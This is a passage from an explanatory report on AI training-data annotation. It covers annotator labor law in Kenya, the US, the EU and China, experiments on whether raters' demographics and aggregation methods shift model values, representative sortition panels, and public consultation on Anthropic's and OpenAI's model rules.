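Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has been sympathetic to the companies. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) found in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* that Sama took the problem to the president when it was sued. Tech workers say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, thirty-five of them, backed by the digital rights group The Oversight Lab, went to court to stop a business bill that they believed would give Sama this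 protection. They said the Senate had never let them comment on it. The government's worry about jobs is reasonable, since clients can leave, as Meta did. But limiting lawsuits to attract clients also takes away one of the few ways to find out what happened inside these offices.

### Employees and contractors in the United States

Many American annotators have to show that they are employees, though they don't have to show that a foreign company can be sued. Contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance.

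Federal wage law uses an "economic reality" test, under which courts weigh several factors to decide whether a worker depends on the company or is in business independently. They include how much the company controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss. California, where Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor all have their headquarters, mostly uses a stricter rule called the ABC test. A worker counts as an employee unless the company proves all three of these:

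- A: the worker is free from the company's control, in practice as well as under the contract.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A company that times annotators to the second will have trouble meeting part A. Part B is a problem for any firm that sells training data, because producing the data is its business. A firm might answer that it only introduces experts to clients, but that claim is harder to defend if it also trains the experts, reviews their work and sets their deadlines. Under part C, a lawyer with a private practice clearly has an independent trade, but it isn't obvious that writing rubrics is the same trade as practicing law.

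California exempts some licensed professionals, including lawyers and doctors, from the ABC test while they practice their profession. Courts apply an older, more flexible test to them instead. The highest-paid annotators may therefore have a weaker claim to be employees than generalists do.

The difference between federal and California law matters most for unpaid time. Suppose an annotator spends five hours of a day on tasks paid at $30 an hour and three unpaid hours on compulsory training. The $150 averages $18.75 an hour over the eight hours, well above the federal minimum of $7.25. Federal law generally lets employers average pay this way over a week. California doesn't, so an employer there would owe at least the state minimum wage for each of the three training hours. At the 2026 rate of $16.90, that comes to $50.70 for the day.

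Former Scale contractors filed two suits in San Francisco in December 2024 and January 2025, claiming that Scale had misclassified and underpaid them. In a third suit, in federal court, plaintiffs alleged psychological harm from writing and reviewing disturbing prompts, including some about suicide and child abuse, without adequate safeguards. The workers in Nairobi reported similar harm, though these plaintiffs worked at home in the United States. In May 2025 a Surge contractor filed a proposed class action alleging misclassification and unpaid training. Mercor has also faced suits over classification. Scale and Surge rejected the accusations.

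The federal Department of Labor investigated Scale's compliance with wage law but dropped the case in May 2025. Companies often settle private wage suits without admitting anything, so workers can receive money without a ruling on whether annotators are employees. Arbitration clauses, which are common in contractor agreements, can also keep disputes out of public view.

### The European Union's directive and a global convention

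The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes it easier for workers to prove that they are employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law and court decisions determine which facts count, so the same annotator could be an employee in Spain and a contractor in another member state.

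The directive covers work done entirely online as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies to companies that organize paid work by individuals at a customer's request, provide the service at least partly electronically, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Many annotation platforms appear to qualify. An ordinary outsourcing office might not, but its staff usually have employment contracts already.

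Coverage depends on where the annotator works. It includes someone in Berlin who labels data for a Californian platform, but not someone in Nairobi who labels data for a German company.

Its rules on management by algorithm also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor or evaluate them, and may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker is entitled to a written reason and can ask for a review.

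This rule could help a worker whose platform account suddenly shows no tasks more than the presumption of employment would. But a platform might leave the account open and stop sending work. Courts would then have to decide whether the platform had "restricted" the account, in which case the rule would apply, or had run out of tasks.

The 27 member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an annotator in a country that is late has to rely on the older national law. Courts there must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

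The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, has been working on global rules for platform work. At its June 2025 conference, governments, employers and unions chose to draft a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiation and vote for June 2026. The 2025 draft covered digital platform workers whether or not they were employees. It had provisions on safety, pay, social security, correct classification of workers' employment status and the use of automated systems, including human review of some decisions such as suspension.

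An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. For annotators, ratification by the countries where they live, such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, would matter more than the ILO's vote to adopt the convention. Those governments share the fear of losing clients that shaped Kenya's response to the Sama cases.

### China's rules on who may label

China regulates annotation mainly as a matter of content security. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear labeling rules, train annotators, and check samples of their work for accuracy. The national cybersecurity standards committee gave more detail in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document it published in February 2024.

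Under that document, a developer must train and test its annotators, and only those who pass may label. The developer must retrain and retest them periodically and can suspend or withdraw their qualification. Nobody may both label and review on the same task. At least one reviewer must approve every item of safety data, while checking a sample is enough for ordinary data.

Separating annotation from review is a sensible control. If an annotator mislabels 5 percent of items and a reviewer independently catches four-fifths of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 1 percent. But a reviewer who learned the same mistaken rule as the annotator will confirm the error.

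The same limit applies to values. The safety rules must cover 31 listed risks. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and also includes discrimination and invasion of privacy. An annotator who thinks a model should discuss a banned political subject openly must still apply the official answer to pass the test. OpenAI's 2022 test for labelers could also screen out dissenters, but it was only one company's test, while the Chinese state sets some of the correct answers for every developer that offers a chatbot to the public.

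China's national standard on annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers the security of labeling tools, the labeling rules, the annotators and the checking of their work. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so it is not binding in itself. But regulators can draw on such standards when they assess a service, which gives companies a strong reason to follow them.

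One of China's 2024 requirements would help workers directly, by making developers give annotators enough time for each labeling task. Outside China, a rater for Google had five minutes to check a three-hour video. The requirement is meant to make the labels accurate, and it doesn't specify how much time is enough. General labor law covers pay, hours and dismissal.

### Working conditions and values

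The American lawsuits, the EU directive, the ILO's draft and the two main Kenyan cases are all about working conditions. They could affect labels indirectly, since annotators who can't be fired without a reason are freer to object to bad instructions, and those paid for reading time have less incentive to skim. But none of them determines whose judgments a company should collect. China's rules, however, require annotators to apply the state's values, whatever their own are.

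The Ethiopian petition against Meta comes closest to asking for representation. Besides compensation, the petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators with the language skills and cultural understanding to judge posts from the region. If they win, a court could require a company to choose moderators partly for their knowledge of the people affected. That still wouldn't give those people a say, because a moderator can understand a community well and disagree with most of it.

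## Experiments on whether it matters who annotates

The laws that cover annotation mostly let companies choose whose judgments they collect. That choice affects a chatbot's values only if different people would label the same answers differently and those differences remain after training. Recent experiments seem to give conflicting results on both points.

### Models trained on different groups

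Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Each person rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

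Every prompt was about gender, and some were openly hostile to women. The answers came from a model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the raters saw a wide range of answers.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. The 18 percent is a difference in odds, not in average ratings. If half of women call an answer toxic, their odds of doing so are 1 to 1. The odds for men are then 0.82 to 1, so 45 percent of them call it toxic. The gap is about five percentage points, and it shrinks when opinion is less evenly split. If 10 percent of women call an answer toxic, about 8 percent of men do.

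The table converts all the reliable differences in the same way:

| Raters, and the group they are compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Share who agree, if the comparison group's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, with liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
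| Black raters, with White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black raters, with White raters | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60, with ages 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These are seven of the 70 differences the researchers tested. Chance alone would produce three or four differences that pass the usual threshold, but several of the seven are too clear to dismiss as chance. Germans and Americans did not differ reliably on anything. People over 60 did not share the low opinion that people in their fifties had of the answers' helpfulness, but only 46 people over 60 took part.

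The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, scored the results. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 3.4 points out of 100.

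The direction of the effect may seem odd, because conservatives and Black raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness. A likely explanation is that generous raters approve more of the weak answers, which the model then learns to imitate.

The scores also depend on what GPT-4o-mini classifies as emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its judgments 85 percent of the time on average, but that does not show whose idea of emotional awareness those judgments reflect. If they are closer to White raters' judgments, a model trained on Black raters' feedback could score lower even if Black users found it more considerate. Asking members of both groups to judge the finished models would show whether this happened.

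The gaps were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and Ali and colleagues used the same number from the comparison group. Any peculiarity in those few hundred ratings would therefore show up in every model. The experiments did not compare two randomly drawn groups, which would have shown how much models differ when their raters differ only by chance.

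### How much members of one group differ

Ali and colleagues also measured agreement within each group on toxicity. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa but can handle more than two raters:

| Group | Agreement on toxicity |
|---|---|
| Black raters | 0.44 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| White raters | 0.35 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |

None of these groups has anything like a shared opinion. Two conservatives often disagree about whether an answer is toxic, so a company cannot learn what conservatives think by hiring just one.

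The regression behind the odds ratios gives a rough idea of how little a rater's gender predicts. It assumes that each rating depends on a hidden score, which includes random variation with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Being a man lowers the hidden score for toxicity by 0.197. In a group that is half men and half women, that difference adds a variance of (0.197 / 2)², or about 0.0097. Gender therefore accounts for at most 0.3 percent of the variation in the hidden score. This small difference can still affect a model when thousands of labels are averaged, because it always shifts ratings in the same direction, while individual differences partly cancel out.

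### Why the method of counting mattered more

On average about three people rated each answer, and they gave different ratings 85 percent of the time. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of turning the toxicity ratings into training data and compared the resulting models with untrained ones. The number of labels in the table follows from the size of the dataset:

| Method | Labels available | Drop in toxicity score, out of 100 |
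|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 22.9 |
| Take a majority vote | 1,761 | 15.8 |
| Use one rater's answer | 1,761 | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than taking a majority vote did. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the 3.4-point difference between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. Replacing one group of raters with another changes each rating only slightly on average, but the method of combining ratings can affect every answer on which people disagree, and they disagreed on most answers.

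Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting did, and the researchers don't report making the datasets equal in size. The unanimous set was so small that its size may explain its poor result better than the loss of dissent does.

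Averaging probably did so much better than voting because there were so few raters. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since both methods produce one label per answer. Suppose three people are asked whether an answer is toxic and choose "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". No rating has a majority, so the software picks one of the three at random. Averaging uses all three. On a scale from 1 to 5 the ratings are 2, 4 and 5, and their average of 3.67 rounds to "agree". With so few raters and five options, many majority votes amount to choosing one person's rating at random, and voting did perform about as well as choosing one person at random. With 20 raters per answer, voting would probably lose less information.

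The models trained on every rating became less toxic, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but nobody tested whether the dissenting raters liked them better. The lower toxicity therefore doesn't show that the models represent those raters better.

Other technical choices also had larger effects than the raters' gender. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and group relative policy optimization by only 2.0. Ratings on a five-point scale beat yes-or-no ratings by 4.4 points, although the researchers derived the yes-or-no ratings from the five-point ones instead of collecting them separately.

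All of this evidence comes from two rich Western countries, and conservatives, older people and gender minorities were underrepresented. The focus on gender limits the findings even more. Men and women may disagree more about insults to women than about most things people ask a chatbot, and liberals and conservatives may disagree more about taxes or policing. The models were also small and mostly stripped of safety training, so they had more room to improve than a commercial chatbot would.

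### Ratings that change when nothing else does

Comparisons between groups assume that each rating reflects an opinion the rater holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that many ratings don't. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

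Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a settled preference:

- Does the person rate the same item similarly on another occasion?
- Does the rating stay about the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- Does it stay the same when the items appear in a different order?
- Does the person take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

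The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the rater had no real preference. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The sample included only inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall.

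Researchers used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 Americans rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, to test whether wording affects ratings. They compared three pairs of requests that they considered the same in meaning but that were worded differently. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

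Some of these changes may be reasonable. In the first request of one of the three pairs, the user asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them". In the second, the user asks for "detailed steps" and mentions only that they are studying the subject. A careful person could rate the second request as more harmful.

The way a question is posed can also change which answers people disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label the same 720 pairs of answers in two formats. In one they rated each answer separately, and in the other they chose the better of the two. The kappa between a student's choices in the two formats was 0.50, not much higher than the kappa of about 0.4 between different students using the same format. Only about a quarter of the items that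 were strongly disputed in one format were also strongly disputed in the other. A company that sends disputed items to more people may therefore be sending items that people disagree about because of its labeling interface.

### Removing noise or removing people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from the harm ratings flips the majority label between harmful and harmless on 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13 points. The details make it doubtful that a company should find and drop unreliable annotators, though these results could suggest doing so.

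The filter does not check whether people give the same item the same rating twice. It is closest to the fourth test, and measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

Suppose two people rate five prompts about theft, which range from a question about how shop alarms work to a plan for a robbery. Suppose also that random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 800:

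| | Ratings | Average | Variance | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the whole theme as harmful | 85, 90, 90, 95, 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Judges each request separately | 10, 30, 50, 80, 95 | 53 | 976 | 1.22 |

The second person counts as far more inconsistent, but might give the same five ratings a week later. Filtering out this person removes someone who draws distinctions and makes the remaining ratings harsher.

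In the real data, annotators who were more inconsistent by this measure also found the prompts less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that unstable judgments make the results more permissive. Part of the correlation may instead come from how inconsistency is measured, because people who find some requests in a theme harmless will have both lower averages and more varied ratings.

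The filter is also broad. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from the full pool, draws from the half who were more consistent than the median changed the labels of 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers don't report how many would change with a random half, but some surely would, since a vote among five people can easily go either way on a close question.

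The 13-point shift is the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated about the same number of prompts, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

A company that checked whether such a filter is fair by comparing the annotators' demographics before and after would probably find little difference, because age, race, income, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. The remaining annotators could still hold noticeably stricter views than the original group about what a chatbot should refuse.

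Repeating items is a better way to find noise. If someone rates the same request at 100 on Monday and 0 on Thursday, at least one of the ratings poorly reflects what that person thinks. A company could then discount the unstable ratings without dropping the people who gave them, and check whether the average opinion changed. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators based on repeated items would produce a better reward model.

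### Everyday dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much less difference between groups. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas and had ten raters from a pool of 550 choose the better course of action in each. In one dilemma, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team. Each choice counted for or against empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of one's emotions.

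The table shows how often people in different groups chose the action that expressed each trait:

| Trait | Across nationalities | Across age groups | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 46–49% | 48–51% | 49% and 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46–50% | 46–51% | 47% and 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 41–47% | 41% and 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41–43% | 41–43% | 42% and 42% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues call these rates consistent across groups, and most of them are. But people aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent of people aged 45 to 54. That is an odds ratio of 1.28, the same size as the gap between conservatives and liberals that Ali and colleagues report as 27.9 percent. The studies seem to conflict partly because the two teams describe gaps of similar size differently.

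The averages could also hide disagreements that cancel out. Suppose 80 percent of younger people favor the empathetic action in a family dispute and 20 percent favor it at work, while older people have the opposite preferences. Both groups would average 50 percent despite disagreeing in both situations. The researchers also wrote scenarios to favor each side about equally often, which would pull every group's average toward the middle.

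The type of question probably explains some of the remaining difference. People's views on booking a cheap trip before checking their savings are less tied to group identity than their views on an insult to women. Taubenfeld and colleagues also give no results by politics or ethnicity, which produced four of the seven reliable gaps in the other study. Nearly all their raters were American or English. Framing may matter too, since choosing between two actions leaves less room for personal standards than deciding how strongly one agrees that an answer is "sensitive".

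### When a small gap becomes a large one

A small difference between raters doesn't always produce a small difference in a model. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models for advice on the same dilemmas, 20 times each, and told them to commit to one option. Even where people were evenly divided, a typical model gave the same advice more than 90 percent of the time. Models from different companies also mostly agreed with each other.

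Standard RLHF can create this kind of uniformity. It rewards high-scoring answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior. If β is the strength of the penalty, a fully trained model chooses between two answers with these odds:

odds of A over B = starting odds × e^(reward gap / β)

Take a model that starts with even odds, and a β of 0.05. If 52 percent of raters prefer A, the usual formula for preference labels gives a reward gap of ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08:

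| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | How often the model chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 83% |
| 48% | −0.08 | 17% |
| 90% | 2.20 | Nearly 100% |
| 86% | 1.82 | Nearly 100% |

A four-point change among the raters reverses the model's usual answer in one case and has no visible effect in the other. Real training is messier and usually stops earlier, but the example shows why an average over many prompts can mislead. Replacing a group of annotators might leave most answers unchanged and reverse a few on which people are closely divided.

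### Testing a frontier model

None of these experiments used a model like ChatGPT or Claude, whose makers probably get most of their preference labels from AI. Human annotators could have a much smaller effect on those models. If the 5-point gap between models shrank in proportion to the human share of labels, a model with 6 percent human labels would have a gap of 0.3 points. With 60 percent, roughly the human share of labels for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade reward model, the gap would be 3 points.

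But the effect of who annotates may not shrink in proportion to the number of human labels. A few people who write rubrics or correct an AI judge can affect far more labels than they write themselves. The judge also learned its preferences partly from earlier annotators, so their influence may continue after the company stops hiring them. To estimate the effect, an outsider would need to know where human judgments enter the process as well as how many there are.

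Small gaps also take many answers to detect. For a yes-or-no measure such as emotional awareness, an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual significance threshold requires roughly 3.92 / gap² answers from each model. That is about 1,600 answers for a gap of 5 percentage points and about 436,000 for a gap of 0.3 points. Giving both models the same prompts would reduce these numbers.

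A convincing test would train otherwise identical models on labels from different groups, using a company's real mixture of human and AI labels. It would need several samples of people from each group, and some groups drawn at random, to separate the effect of politics or ethnicity from chance differences in who signed up. The prompts should resemble what users ask, with extra ones on questions that closely divide people. People from each group should judge the results, because an AI judge's ratings may already match one group's preferences more closely than another's.

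Few companies would train a frontier model several times to test this, but one that knows which annotator supplied each label could retrain only the reward model. It could leave out one group of annotators at a time and count how often the top-scoring answer changes among answers the chatbot has already written. It could do the same with the people whose labels it used to check its AI judge. If hardly any top answers changed, the choice of annotators would matter little at that stage. If many changed on questions about, say, religion or self-harm, the company would know where its choice of annotators mattered most.

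## Panels chosen to represent the public

A company that thinks the choice of annotators matters could recruit them the way pollsters recruit respondents, so that the group resembles its chatbot's users. It would then need to know who gave each label, which most preference datasets don't record. The main exception is PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings.

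### Who took part in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The participants filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with chatbots. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The work took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

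In the United States and Britain, Prolific could match samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Outside those two countries, its workers live mostly in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of people. The full group still leans White, Western and educated.

The researchers then simulated letting a small group pick one chatbot for everybody. Some groups were random draws of 10 to 100 people from a representative sample. Others were 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups more often picked a model that suited the population badly, and groups from a single demographic tended to pick models that suited people outside it worse.

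Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but they chose worse for people who were not White. A company that judged panels only by average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel.

Even the most popular model fell short of a majority when Americans compared it with three others picked at random. They chose it at most 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from choosing at random.

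### Correcting a skewed pool

A company that already has a skewed pool can give more weight to the people it has too few of. Suppose 100 annotators say whether a chatbot should tell a user bluntly that their business plan will fail. Eighty of the annotators have a degree, compared with 40 percent of the population. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool:

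| | People in the pool | Share of the population | Prefer the blunt answer | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 80 | 40% | 56 (70%) | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 |
| No degree | 20 | 60% | 6 (30%) | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 |

Weighting the responses lowers the share who prefer the blunt answer from 62 percent to 46 percent ((56 × 0.5 + 6 × 3) / 100 = 0.46), so the chatbot should learn the gentler one.

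The correction costs precision, because a few people now count for a lot. The usual measure is the same as the effective number of annotators, written here with weights:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 50

The 100 annotators are about as informative as 50 people chosen in the right proportions. If only five of the 100 had no degree, each would need a weight of 12, and the effective sample would fall to about 14. One of those five could then move the result by 12 percentage points by changing their mind.

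Weighting also assumes that the people in the pool resemble the people they represent. Adults without a degree who take online studies in English on Prolific may think differently from other adults without a degree, and weighting cannot correct for that.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Sortition is the random selection of a panel, usually under quotas. Organizers of citizens' assemblies use it to get a group that resembles the public without letting anyone handpick the members. To draw a panel of 20 from the pool above, they would need 8 people with a degree and 12 without. A graduate would have an 8 in 80 (10 percent) chance of being chosen, and a non-graduate 12 in 20 (60 percent). This six-to-one ratio is the same as the ratio between the weights. The panel could have at most 33 members, because 60 percent must be non-graduates and the pool has only 20.

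*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to PRISM, with quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. With seven quotas, some volunteers are hard to fit into any panel and could have almost no chance of being chosen. The researchers therefore used LEXIMIN, an algorithm that picks the lottery that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Two people with the same recorded traits always have the same chance.

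The largest panel that met the quotas to within a tenth of each target share had 145 members, drawn from 1,394 eligible raters. Of these members, 56 came from PRISM's American study, 27 from the British one, and the rest from elsewhere. The panel roughly matched the United States in its shares of married people and Protestants, though most of its members apparently lived in other countries. The quotas also applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

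Sana and colleagues trained copies of small Llama models with DPO. One copy learned only from the panel. Another learned from all 1,394 raters, with each person weighted by their chance of selection:

training loss = sum over all raters of (chance of selection / 145) × that rater's average loss

Because the formula averages each rater's comparisons first, a rater who made 100 comparisons counts the same as one with equal weight who made ten. Sana and colleagues prove that this loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. In principle, weighting therefore lets a company represent the typical panel without discarding nine-tenths of the data.

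### What the panel changed

To test the models, the researchers needed a separate record of what Americans want from AI. They used the 75 rules from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic asked the public to help write principles for a model. About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

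GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, and then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. The best of five answers earns 4 points in this table and the worst earns none. The results are for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Source of the training data | People | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
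| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted one in 62 percent of direct comparisons, and the ranking was the same for two smaller models. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values.

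Balanced demographics probably don't fully explain the panel's success, because weighting brought only about a seventh of the same gain. The weighted model's loss is the average over all possible panels, so weighting should have brought most of the gain if demographics were the explanation.

Repetition may also explain part of the panel model's higher score. Every model trained for the same number of steps, enough to go through the full dataset twice, so the US sample's comparisons came up about 12 times each and the panel's about 20 times. The scores rise in the same order. The researchers also shortened the training on the two small datasets until those models had changed about as much as the others. The ranking held, but the panel's comparisons still came up about 12 times each. Training a model on 145 raters drawn without quotas would show how much of the gain comes from having a small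 dataset, but none of the five models was trained that way. The researchers also drew only one panel, which may have produced a good result by chance.

The fairest test compares the weighted and unweighted models, since both learned from the same 57,750 comparisons. The weighted model won 52 percent of the time. Even this small lead could come partly from giving people who made few comparisons the same influence as everyone else, a step the unweighted version doesn't seem to have included.

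Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, PRISM's participants also chose their own subjects. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women more about gender. Giving a group more weight therefore changes both the subjects the model is trained on and the answers it learns to prefer. A panel meant to settle how a chatbot should treat abortion would have to ask all its members the same questions.

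### Choices that leave no room to disagree

Even a perfectly representative panel can express preferences only about the ways in which the answers it sees differ. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to say to a daughter who wants to move in with her boyfriend. Forty percent of the panel would like the chatbot to stress family duty, and the rest would like it to stress her independence. If both answers stress independence, everyone has to choose based on something else, such as length or warmth. The disagreement about family duty doesn't appear in the labels, and a company could read them as consensus.

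This can happen often. Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers to this question stress independence and 10 percent stress duty. If the software draws two answers at random, the chance that they differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. If it draws four, the chance that all of them stress independence is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Taking answers from different companies' models does little to help, because sets of answers from several models varied too little to teach a new model what people prefer, even on two of the main dimensions along which values differ around the world.

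That study's remedy is to choose answers together, so that including one makes a similar one less likely to appear. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling and used it to build a dataset called Community Alignment. The dataset's 15,000 participants came from five countries through the polling company YouGov, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). It includes 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question, which PRISM mostly doesn't allow.

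PRISM used answers from 21 models available in 2023 and did not take this precaution. The sortition panel used the same answers, so reweighting its members can't add an option that none of them saw.

### The public and the rule documents

Collective Constitutional AI avoided part of this problem because participants wrote the statements themselves. But if the votes were spread evenly, each statement got only about 34 votes, from about 3 percent of the participants. Someone also had to decide which statements to merge or drop to turn 1,127 of them into 75 rules. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Anthropic employees wrote the much longer version of January 2026.

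OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which the company said did not yet reflect broad perspectives. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort in August 2025, again with about 1,000 participants. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

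Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their views with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

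Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. An AI model searched the rankings for patterns, drafted new rules and tested whether they raised agreement. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted rules by hand. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent in one conversation. The automated method missed this preference.

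The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the main outcomes:

- OpenAI adopted clearer wording on political content. ChatGPT may write it for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the traits of a particular person or group to manipulate them.
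- Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused, citing the risk of political targeting on a large scale.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fit its own earlier intentions, but put it off until it had done more work on safeguards.

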